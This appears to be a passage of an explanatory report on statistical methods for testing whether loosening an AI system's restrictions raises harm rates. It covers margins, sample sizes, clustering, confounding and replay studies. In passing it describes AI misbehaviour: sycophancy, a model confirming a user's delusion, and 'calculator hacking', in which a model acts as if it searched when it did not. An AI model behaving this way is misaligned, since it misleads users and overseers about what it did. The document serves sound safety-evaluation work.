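Suppose the developer waits for the 40-versus-76 result, sees that the upper bound is 2.69, and then declares a margin of 3. The light configuration passes, but a developer that picks the margin this way can pass with any result, even when the true increase is unacceptable, because there is always some margin above the upper bound. The usual 5% limit on false claims assumes that the developer fixed the margin before the data came in.

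The temptation to raise the margin is greater when the result is close. In the shared-harms comparison, the upper bound was 1.06 and the margin was 1. A developer could sincerely argue that 1.1 is just as defensible as 1, and might be right, but probably wouldn't have reconsidered the margin if the bound had been 0.95.

In *PRISM* (October 2026), Bonás, Almeida and colleagues were open about choosing a margin late. They changed AI models' internal activity in ways that made harmful actions more or less likely. In one part, they compared changes based on a model's own behaviour with changes based on the behaviour of a compressed copy. Their planned analysis showed neither that one method was better nor that the two were equivalent. A reviewer then suggested a margin of 7 percentage points in either direction, and all five intervals they tested fell inside it.

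Bonás and colleagues say that this margin was "neither prespecified nor independently established as practically negligible", and they rightly call the analysis exploratory. One of the intervals extended to −5.47 points, so that comparison would have failed with a margin of 5 points.

Seven points is also a large margin for one of the models, Ministral-3-8B, because both methods changed its rate of harmful actions by only 6 to 7 points. If one method had worked and the other had done nothing, the difference between them would still have been within the margin. The FDA's rule that M2 can never exceed M1 is meant to prevent this. None of the intervals for this model extended beyond 3.4 points, so the two methods probably did have similar effects, but passing the 7-point test adds almost no evidence for that.

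### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

If margins are so hard to justify, researchers could stop testing against them and instead report how large an increase the data have ruled out. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) proposes reporting a *data-dependent margin*, a number calculated so that the true effect is below it with a stated probability, such as 95%. For the harm-rate comparison, this is the upper confidence bound, 2.69 per 10,000. The developer would report, "We are 95% confident that the increase is below 2.69 per 10,000," and would not declare a pass or a failure.

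Reporting the bound lets different people use the same number. A company that plans 100,000 sessions a year can calculate that it should expect at most about 27 extra harmful sessions. For a government looking at 50 million sessions, the limit is about 13,450. Koobs and Koning prove that for any decision whose loss rises with the size of the effect, there is a 95% probability that the true loss will be no higher than the loss calculated from the bound. The company and the government would learn much less from a pass against a margin of 3.

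*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that none of eight AI models did better than chance when asked whether someone had altered their internal computation. The paper adds that any ability the data could have missed would raise a model's score by less than 0.15 percentage points over the 50% expected from guessing.

Koobs and Koning discuss two objections to data-dependent margins, which are calculated from the study's own data. Campbell and Gustafson pointed out that the data always pass against such a margin, so passing means nothing. Ng observed that an exact repeat of the study would pass against the first study's margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that both objections assume the margin is a test, when it is meant to help people make decisions. This reply seems right as long as nobody presents the margin as a test that was passed. It is useful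 to report that the increase is probably below 2.69, but reporting "non-inferior at a margin of 2.69" would mislead most readers.

Researchers could still manipulate the result by choosing the confidence level after seeing the data. In the example, the bound is 2.69 with 95% confidence and 2.49 with 90%, so a developer that wants to stay under 2.5 could report only the 90% bound. The stated confidence is no longer guaranteed if the data influenced the choice of level.

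Koobs and Koning solve this with *e-values*, a measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so large values are rare. They use e-values to calculate a margin for each confidence level, and readers can look at the resulting curve before choosing a point on it. The guarantee then holds in a weaker, average sense, and the bounds are wider. With a simple e-value for normally distributed data, the 95% bound in the example rises from 2.69 to about 3.1, and the 90% bound from 2.49 to about 3.0. Analysts can also multiply e-values from independent studies, which would help a regulator combine results from several developers.

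This leaves open how much harm is too much, and moves that decision from the analyst to whoever uses the result. That person may also be tempted to find 2.69 acceptable after seeing it, and if the developer decides, little has changed. A developer should therefore publish its margin and reasons before collecting data, and report the upper bound whether or not the light configuration passes. Readers who think the margin was too generous can compare the bound with a margin of their own.

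## How much data do rare harms require?

Before collecting any data, a developer that has fixed a margin can calculate how much it needs. The shared-harms study, with 200,000 sessions per configuration and a margin of 1 per 10,000, was slightly too small. If both configurations had truly produced 2 harmful sessions per 10,000, the study would have had about a 72% chance of passing. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance, which would have required about 247,000 sessions per configuration.

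### The basic formula

When the true harm rates are equal, each configuration needs this many sessions:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the harm rate. Setting z_α to 1.645 limits the chance of a false pass to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an acceptable configuration an 80% chance of passing.

The light configuration passes if the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. When the true rates are equal, the observed difference is below 0.842 standard errors in 80% of studies. For the configuration to pass that often, the margin must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. The standard error is √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n), and solving for n gives the formula.

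With a margin of half the baseline rate, the results are:

| True harm rate | Margin (percentage points) | Sessions per configuration | Expected harmful sessions per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 4,900 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 49,000 | 49 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 495,000 | 49 |

The study needs about 49 harmful sessions under each configuration, no matter how rare the harm is. If the harm is ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many sessions in total to observe that many.

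*artbin*, which describes a sample-size program for medical trials, includes an example that can be used to check the formula. It assumes 90% survival in both groups and a margin of 5 percentage points. The program calculates that each group needs 457 patients, while the formula gives 445. The results differ because the program uses a slightly different test.

*Through the looking glass* explains that researchers planning non-inferiority trials usually assume both treatments work equally well. They need far fewer patients if the new treatment is a little better, but loosening an AI's restrictions is more likely to make harm a little worse. If the margin is 1 per 10,000 and the true increase is 0.3, only 0.7 of the margin remains, and the study needs about 543,000 sessions per configuration instead of 247,000. A developer that expects a small increase should account for it when choosing the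 sample size, because otherwise the study will probably be inconclusive.

The two groups don't have to be the same size. A trusted access programme may have a few hundred users while the strict configuration has millions. Adding sessions from the strict configuration reduces the number needed from the light one, but only up to a point. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the light configuration needs about 49,000 sessions if the groups are equal, 27,000 if the strict group is ten times larger, and never fewer than about 25,000.

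The formula becomes unreliable when a study expects very few events. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a version of it for trials where the rates are not close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 per 10,000 and the margin is 1 per 10,000. The formula then gives a sample size of only 24,700 sessions per configuration, which would include an average of about 0.5 harmful sessions. Even if the light configuration produced no harmful sessions, its true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per 10,000, so the study couldn't pass.

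These figures apply only if the developer analyzes the results once, at the end. A developer that checks the results every week and stops the first time they pass needs stricter rules for passing.

### Counting events for a ratio limit

For a limit on the ratio of the two harm rates, it is easier to calculate the number of events. With equal exposure and equal true rates:

total harmful events = 4(z_α + z_β)² ÷ (ln ratio limit)²

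The 4 appears because each configuration contributes half of the events, so the variance of the log ratio is 4 divided by the total. Using the same error rate and power as before:

| Ratio limit | Total harmful events | Sessions per configuration at 0.1% | Sessions per configuration at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 26,000 | 257,000 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 75,000 | 752,000 |
| 1.3 | 360 | 180,000 | 1,800,000 |

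The same formula gives the 120 and 610 events in the FDA's diabetes rules, once it uses a 95% interval and 90% power.

A ratio limit of 1.5 and a margin of half the baseline rate both allow a 50% increase, but the ratio test needs 150 events in total and the difference test only 99. The difference test's margin is a fixed number based on the baseline rate the developer expected. The ratio limit depends on the actual rate under the stricter deployment, so the study has to estimate that rate well too. With the ratio test, though, the developer doesn't need to know the baseline rate in advance and can keep collecting data until it has 150 events.

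### When nobody sees any harm

If a configuration produces no harmful events in n independent sessions, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. After 200,000 sessions with no harmful events, the 95% upper bound is 0.15 per 10,000, or about 1 in 67,000. The 3 becomes 2.3 for a 90% bound and 4.6 for a 99% bound.

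*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a study reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients and the length of follow-up.

Drug regulators also use the rule to label how common a side effect is when it appears only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this labels some side effects never observed in the trials as more common than they really are. A drug tested on 300 people has an upper bound of 1% for every side effect that nobody had. A new access tier with 300 sessions without harm would have the same bound because the developer had so little data, not because there was any sign of danger.

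Finding zero events under both configurations is very weak evidence about how their harm rates compare. Suppose the true rates are 0.2 events per 10,000 sessions under the strict configuration and 1.0 under the light one. A study with 10,000 sessions of each would find no harm in either about 30% of the time, even though the light configuration causes harm five times as often.

The light configuration can still pass a difference test if it produces no harms in slightly more than 30,000 sessions. Its rate is then probably below 1 per 10,000, and if so, its increase over the strict configuration's rate is too. This conclusion doesn't depend on the strict sessions. The result is useful if 1 per 10,000 is an acceptable rate, but it is also compatible with a ninetyfold rise, from 0.01 to 0.9 per 10,000.

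Analysts can't calculate a risk ratio when the stricter deployment has no harmful events. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists the usual alternatives, including reporting only the difference, Bayesian methods, and a "continuity correction", which adds a small number to each count. If neither deployment has any events, adding half an event to each count gives a ratio of exactly 1, which readers could easily mistake for a finding even though its 95% upper bound is about 27. A Bayesian analysis always gives an answer, but with no events the answer comes mostly from the prior.

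When harmful events are few, analysts can use an exact calculation instead of the normal approximation. If exposure is equal and the light configuration's rate of harm is twice the strict one's, each harmful event has a two-thirds chance of coming from the light configuration. To test a ratio limit of 2, analysts calculate the probability of seeing so few light events if the true ratio were 2. In the earlier study, with 4 harmful sessions under each configuration, that probability is 26%, far above the 5% threshold, and the ratio could be as high as 4.2. A light configuration with no harmful events can pass only if the strict one has at least three. For a difference margin, analysts can use an exact test that checks the worst case over all possible baseline rates.

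The unit of exposure determines which probability distribution to use. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the binomial when the denominator is a number of patients and the Poisson when it is patient-years. For an AI deployment, the binomial would apply to a number of sessions or accounts, and the Poisson to hours of agent activity. The two distributions give almost the same result when harms are rare.

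### Bounding one rate and comparing two

Red-team evaluations often use a few hundred prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often eight well-known sets of test prompts would detect a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts and would detect the fall about 15% of the time. The largest, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, would detect it about 59% of the time. Of two of the best-known sets, AdvBench would detect it 23% of the time and HarmBench 19%.

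A one-sided 5% test would need about 3,679 prompts per model to reach 80% power. This is fewer than the 4,900 in the non-inferiority example because one of the two rates is only 0.5%, and a lower rate has a smaller variance.

Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, and the sets don't all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is multiple choice. The percentages therefore describe what a test of a given size can do, not how good each test is. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the sets would be large enough.

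Showing that one model's harm rate is low takes much less data than comparing two models. If a model's true rate is 1%, the chance that it gives no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts is less than 5%, so seeing none is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Seven of the eight sets are large enough for this test. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 7,358 prompts across the two models, about 25 times as many.

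A developer could easily mistake a low harm rate for evidence that loosening the restrictions made no difference. Suppose the light configuration gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench. Its harm rate on prompts like these is then probably below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. If the strict configuration's rate is 0.05%, the light configuration's could still be ten times higher, because 0.5% is below that bound.

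The smaller task is also hard when harm is rare. If a model's true rate of harm were 0.1%, it would show no harm on AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight sets contains.

### Rates measured in real conversations

To plan a study, a developer needs a realistic baseline rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often conversations had *disempowerment potential*, meaning that they could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In a severe case involving false beliefs, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

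Anthropic reports the severe rates in the second column below. The last two columns apply the sample-size formulas to them:

| Type of severe potential | Measured rate | Conversations per configuration, margin of half the rate | Conversations per configuration, ratio limit of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 64,000 | 234,000 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 104,000 | 377,000 |
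| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 297,000 | 1,080,000 |

These rates measure potential rather than confirmed harm, because the researchers couldn't see what users did afterwards. Signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many users never return to say what happened.

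A large developer could collect enough data to study harms at these rates. One week's sample, split evenly between two configurations, would be enough for every figure in the table except the 1.08 million. A small programme might need years for even the easiest comparison.

A study can collect events faster by concentrating on topics where they are common. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software development. At 8%, a study with a margin of half that rate needs only about 570 conversations per configuration. But the result would apply only to that topic, and to a much broader category of harm than the severe cases.

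### Many sessions from one account

The calculations so far treat sessions as independent, but the same person often opens many of them. If one fraudster is responsible for all 40 harmful sessions under the strict configuration, the developer has learned about one fraudster, not 40. The *design effect* measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the average number of sessions per account and ρ is the *intra-cluster correlation*, which measures how similar sessions from the same account are. For rare harms, ρ is roughly the chance that a session is harmful, given that another session from the same account was. The *effective sample size* is the number of sessions divided by the design effect.

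Suppose 10,000 accounts under each configuration open 20 sessions each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so each configuration's 200,000 sessions provide about as much information as 103,000 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 1.95, an increase of about 40%. With 44 harmful sessions under the light configuration and 40 under the stricter one, the upper bound on the increase was 0.95 per 10,000 when sessions were treated as independent, and the light configuration just passed. Allowing for repeat users raises the bound to 1.25 per 10,000, so the light configuration fails.

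Clustering reduces the effective sample most in small, heavily used programmes. If 200 vetted specialists open 100,000 sessions a year and the harm rate is 0.2%, the basic formula gives a required sample of about 25,000 sessions, or three months of use. But each specialist contributes 500 sessions a year, so with ρ at 0.05 the design effect is 26 and a year's effective sample is under 4,000. Watching the same people for longer hardly helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 200 ÷ 0.05, or 4,000. To reach 25,000, the developer would need more than 1,200 specialists under each configuration.

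The formula is an approximation that works best when accounts have similar numbers of sessions, and a few very heavy users make the problem worse. Analysts can instead count the accounts with at least one harmful session, or calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole accounts. The rule of three needs the same correction. If the 200,000 clean sessions came from 10,000 accounts, it is safer to say that fewer than about 1 account in 3,300 would have a harmful session.

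Harmful sessions can also cluster across accounts. One criminal can open many accounts, and a newly published jailbreak can produce harmful sessions in thousands of unrelated accounts in the same week. Privacy rules can hide this clustering. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't tell how many came from the same person. Their confidence intervals treat conversations as independent.

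Test prompts also come in clusters, because researchers often write many from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation (ρ) of 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. Likewise, if an expert tries a hundred attacks and adjusts each one based on the last answer, the whole series counts as one trial.

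Kaur also describes how an older safety report, on Claude 2, mixed two units, prompts and answers. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful answer, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of answers that are harmful matters most to users, but readers can't calculate it because the report doesn't include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

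### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Before release, a developer can estimate how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt, which is a narrower question and needs less data. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always produced the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When each request was tried 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

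Repeating every prompt thousands of times is expensive, so they used *importance sampling*:

1. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusal.
2. The unsafe version answers the prompt many times, and another AI model judges which answers are harmful.
3. Each harmful answer gets a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.
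4. The sum of the weights, divided by the total number of answers, estimates the original model's harm probability.

Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 ÷ 500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

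The unsafe version must stay close to the original, or the weights vary wildly. So Angell and colleagues mix the two models' word probabilities, or switch to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The method needs the model's weights, so most outside researchers can't use it on a commercial model, though the developer can. It also needs a reliable judge and a fixed set of prompts. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the probability of harm. On the model Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a harm probability of about 1 in a million, but the most harmful of 25 rewordings had a probability of 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of what users will get.

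*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, without needing any examples of it. The researchers tested it on small models and events as rare as 1 in a billion, where plain sampling would take about 100 billion attempts to estimate the probability to within about 10%. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling. Most of the events were appearances of a particular word rather than actual harms. The researchers chose them because they could check the true probability.

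In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare harms occur without using an unsafe model. They pause the original model partway through its answers, copy the answers that seem to be heading towards harm, and drop some of the others. They weight the answers so that the estimate is right on average even if they guess badly about which ones will turn out to be harmful. They can reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes.

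A developer could estimate the harm probability of each prompt under both configurations and compare the averages. If the configurations differ only in an outer filter, the developer would count an answer as harmful only when the filter lets it through. But very rare events remain hard to compare precisely. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues' estimates had a 95th-percentile error of about a factor of 16 on average for events below 1 in 10 million. That may be accurate enough to tell whether a risk is closer to 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, but not to test a ratio limit of 1.5. They also warn that the method can miss kinds of failure that the altered model never produces, and the samples would not show that anything was missed. If one configuration has more of these failures, the comparison will be wrong.

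### Extrapolating from milder harms

Another way to reduce the data needed is to extrapolate. Analysts score the severity of many answers, fit a curve to the worst few per cent, and use it to estimate the frequency of answers worse than any they have seen. The estimate depends heavily on the *tail index*, a number that describes how quickly extreme scores become rarer. Two configurations with the same average severity could have very different tail indices.

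Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that differences in tail index can easily be illusory. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding random noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference shrank to 0.009. The estimate uses only the worst 5% of answers, so the pilot's estimates were based on 100 answers per condition. Detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% power takes at least about 1,570 such answers per condition, which requires 31,400 prompts. A standard check of how well the curve fitted did not reveal the problem.

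Zhou found two more false alarms. The toxicity scores can't go above 1, so very toxic answers piled up just below it and distorted the curve. One pair of models also seemed to differ when the analysis used the worst 3% of answers, but the result didn't hold at nearby cut-offs. The study covers four models and one set of prompts, so it doesn't rule out tail estimates in general. It also doesn't count against importance sampling, which estimates a probability directly instead of fitting a curve. But a tail index from a few thousand prompts isn't good evidence that a looser configuration adds no extreme harm.

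### Catastrophic harms

Comparing rates is impractical for the worst harms because it would take decades, and developers replace their models every few months. In the earlier example, a grave harm happens once in 100 million sessions, and the product has 50 million sessions a year. Even a loose ratio limit of 2 would require about 2.6 billion sessions under each configuration, or 51 years of use for each.

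The study would also need about 51 grave events. If the harm is a mass-casualty attack, no one would let the study run until that many had occurred, and the light configuration would be withdrawn after the first attack traced to it.

Relying on a clean record instead would be impractical, because the developer would need 300 million sessions without a single event to show that the light configuration's rate is below 1 in 100 million. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100 million, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in that many sessions.

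Larger sets of test prompts don't solve the problem either. Kaur considers a benchmark of 100,000 independent prompts, far more than any of the eight sets contains. If a model's harm rate is either p or half of p, and p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a result with no harm on any prompt can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of weapons risk is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates.

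Developers can instead count more common events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as answers that give a novice a working step towards a weapon. If these occur in 1 in 10,000 relevant requests, a comparison needs about 495,000 requests per configuration, which might be feasible. But these counts are evidence about catastrophes only if they predict how many attacks happen, and there have been almost no attacks to test this against.

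## Are the users and requests comparable?

Even a study with millions of sessions can give the wrong answer if different kinds of people use the two configurations. Light configurations usually go to vetted customers. For example, OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is open only to select institutions, which OpenAI judges partly on their biosafety and security controls. Customers like these would probably do little harm with any configuration.

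Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. A third factor, here the type of user, affects both which configuration people get and how much harm they do. Suppose that low-risk users make up most of the light configuration's traffic but less than half of the strict one's:

| Users | Strict: harmful / sessions | Light: harmful / sessions | Strict, per 10,000 | Light, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
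| Low-risk | 4 / 80,000 | 16 / 160,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| High-risk | 36 / 120,000 | 24 / 40,000 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| All | 40 / 200,000 | 40 / 200,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The light configuration doubles the harm rate for both kinds of user, but the two configurations have the same overall rate. The light configuration passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 per 10,000, because the upper bound on the increase is 0.74 per 10,000. If the developer moved everyone on the strict configuration to the light one, those users' harmful sessions would rise from 40 to 80.

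The overall comparison still shows that the vetted programme, as the developer runs it, produces no more harm per session than the public product. That may be all an insurer of the programme needs to know, but it doesn't justify opening the light configuration to everyone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These users may do more harm than average even with the extra restrictions, so confounding could make strictness appear to cause harm in a simple comparison. Differences in requests can also make a light configuration look worse than it is. For example, professional penetration testers ask for exploits every day, so their sessions offer more opportunities for something to go wrong than an average user's.

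### Random assignment

The best way to make the groups comparable is to assign configurations at random. If a developer gives the light configuration to a random half of 20,000 accounts, the two halves will have about the same mix of skills and intentions, including intentions that nobody can measure. Any difference in harm too large to be chance is then an effect of the configuration.

But a developer can't reasonably give randomly chosen members of the public a model that writes working exploits in order to measure the harm. The potential victims haven't agreed to take part, and critics raised the same objection to the trials of longer shifts for doctors. Random assignment is therefore easier to justify for mild harms than for the severe ones that people most want to know about.

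Some experiments are easier to defend. If a trusted access programme has approved 1,000 applicants but can only admit 500 this quarter, it can choose the 500 by lottery and use those still waiting as the strict group. A developer could also randomly tighten the restrictions for some users of an existing light configuration, which exposes nobody to extra misuse but may hinder legitimate work. A developer that has already decided to loosen a filter for everyone can start with a random half of accounts.

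A lottery among approved defenders measures the effect only for that group. Even if the light configuration adds no harm there, it might double harm among people the programme would have rejected.

Developers already run randomised experiments, known as A/B tests, on their ordinary products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early A/B tests of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying ones. OpenAI compared two models, but the same method would work for comparing two levels of restriction.

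Sometimes users in one group affect those in the other. An employee with the light configuration may run requests for a colleague who doesn't have it, or share a jailbreak that works on both configurations. Network experimentation deals with this by assigning whole clusters of connected people to the same configuration. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes how analysts can restrict the comparison to clusters with at least one affected user, while still counting everyone in those clusters. For AI, the clusters could be companies, universities or regions.

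Assigning clusters reduces precision. If each configuration goes to 100 companies with 2,000 sessions each, and the correlation between sessions from the same company is only 0.001, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.001, or about 3. Each configuration's 200,000 sessions then provide about as much information as 67,000 independent ones. The problem is much worse with a few large regions, because one fraud ring in one region could determine the result. Regions also don't fully separate people, since a jailbreak posted online can reach all of them in a day.

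### Before and after, with a control group

If a developer can't assign users at random, it can measure harm before and after loosening the restrictions for one group, and compare the change with the change in a group whose restrictions stayed the same. Suppose both groups start at 2.0 harmful sessions per 10,000. After the loosening, the first group rises to 3.0, but the other rises to 2.6 because a new jailbreak is spreading. The estimated effect of the loosening is the difference between the two changes:

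(3.0 − 2.0) − (2.6 − 2.0) = 0.4 per 10,000

Without the control group, the developer would have blamed the loosening for the whole increase of 1.0. The design allows the groups to start with different harm rates, so it removes the part of the vetting problem that stays constant over time. It works only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the loosening. Analysts can make this more credible by showing that the rates moved together for months beforehand, but they can't prove it. A new exploit technique, for example, might change the harm rate only among the security professionals.

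The estimate also combines the chance errors of four counts. With 200,000 sessions per group in each period, the 90% interval for the effect would run from about −0.7 to 1.5 per 10,000 sessions, so the developer couldn't rule out an increase of 1 per 10,000.

The control group matters because harm rates can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In the median category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions, but a developer that compared June with July without a control group would have the same problem.

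When everyone's restrictions change on the same day, analysts have no control group. This happened on 1 July 2026, when Fable 5 returned from its suspension and Anthropic applied the new cyber classifier to every user. Analysts could compare cyber requests with requests about fraud, which the new classifier wasn't meant to block. This is a weak control, because criminals may also have changed their habits during the suspension. If Anthropic had introduced the classifier region by region over several weeks, the later regions could have served as controls for the earlier ones.

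### Matching and weighting

Developers most often have data on people who were in each configuration because they applied for it or someone approved them. To make the groups comparable, analysts can match each user of the light configuration with a similar user of the strict one, or give more weight to the types of user who are too rare in one group.

In the example where vetting hid a doubling, 40% of the strict configuration's sessions come from low-risk users and 60% from high-risk ones. Applying the light configuration's rates to that mix gives:

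0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 6.0 = 4.0 per 10,000

Weighting therefore recovers the doubling, from 2.0 to 4.0 per 10,000. The 90% interval for the increase is about 0.7 to 3.3 per 10,000, nearly twice as wide as the unweighted interval, because 40,000 high-risk sessions under the light configuration now represent 120,000.

Weighting works here only because the analysts know which users are high-risk and some of those users got the light configuration. If vetting had kept them all out, there would be no data on what they do with it, and weighting could not make up for that. Intent is also hard to measure. Analysts can record a user's profession, country and account age, but a criminal with a respectable job will look like a good match for an honest engineer.

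Analysts can calculate how much a hidden difference between users would matter. Suppose the weighted harm rates are equal, but malicious users account for 10% of the strict configuration's sessions and 2% of the light configuration's. If malicious users cause ten times as much harm as others, the strict configuration would have (0.1 × 10 + 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 10 + 0.98), or 1.6 times, as much harm even under identical restrictions. Equal rates would then mean the light configuration had increased harm by about 60%. The hidden difference in this example is modest, so a matched comparison probably can't support a ratio limit as tight as 1.5 between vetted and unvetted users.

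A better comparison is between approved users who have activated the light configuration and approved users who are still waiting for their administrator to activate it, because both groups have passed the same checks. Comparing the same person's sessions with the configuration on and off may be worse, because people are likely to turn it on for their riskiest work.

### Replaying the same requests

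Developers can avoid differences between users by sending the same requests to both configurations. Williams and colleagues developed a version of this for predicting how often a new model will misbehave:

1. They take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and remove information that identifies the user.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next answer.
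4. Another AI model labels the answers, which gives an estimated rate for each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, they measure the real rates in the same way and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The rates predicted by the replay were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the real rate changed by at least half between models, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

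The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without them, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

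An error of that size is too large for a ratio limit of 1.5, but comparing two configurations should be more accurate than predicting one rate. If the replay software halves the measured harm rate under both configurations, the ratio of the two rates is still correct. The error matters when it affects only one configuration, for example because the software fails to reproduce a tool that only the light configuration is allowed to use.

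Tools make replay difficult because an agent's next step depends on what its last command did. Rerunning old commands on live systems could also cause the harm that developers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had one AI model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and other records. A second model, asked to pick the real session from each pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

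Outside researchers usually can't get a developer's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for recent private data. OpenAI calls WildChat a "loose but useful proxy". It would be less useful for comparing cyber tiers, since few of those chats involved running agents against corporate networks.

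### How users adapt to restrictions

A replay uses requests that people wrote for a different configuration. People who know that a chatbot refuses to write exploits will stop asking, disguise the request or go elsewhere. None of them will send the follow-up questions that a real answer would have prompted. The strict configuration's logs therefore contain too few of the requests that matter most.

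For example, suppose 50 in every 10,000 logged conversations under the strict configuration include a request for an exploit, and the light configuration would give a harmful answer to 40 of them. The replay predicts 40 harmful conversations per 10,000. But once people learn that the light configuration answers such requests, 200 in every 10,000 conversations might include a request for an exploit. At the same rate of harmful answers, the real figure would be 160, four times the prediction.

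How quickly users adapt depends partly on whether they can see the restriction. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it didn't tell users when a safeguard had intervened in requests about developing frontier language models. It soon decided to make these interventions visible. The company explained that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026, a blog about software and AI). Anthropic was worried about people who deliberately look for the limits, but ordinary users also learn from visible refusals.

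In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of conversation instead of one. This is only slightly reassuring, because each new model in their study replaced a similar one in the same product, so users had little reason to change what they asked for. They warn that their results don't show the method would work after a large, sudden change in what a model lets people do. Many light configurations are meant to make such a change.

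A developer with logs from both configurations can also run the replay in reverse, sending the light configuration's requests to the strict one. If loosening seems to add 40 harmful conversations per 10,000 on one set of requests and 160 on the other, the result depends heavily on who is asking and what they ask for. A replay can't separate the two, but a small randomised experiment among approved users could.

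### Results on difficult test prompts

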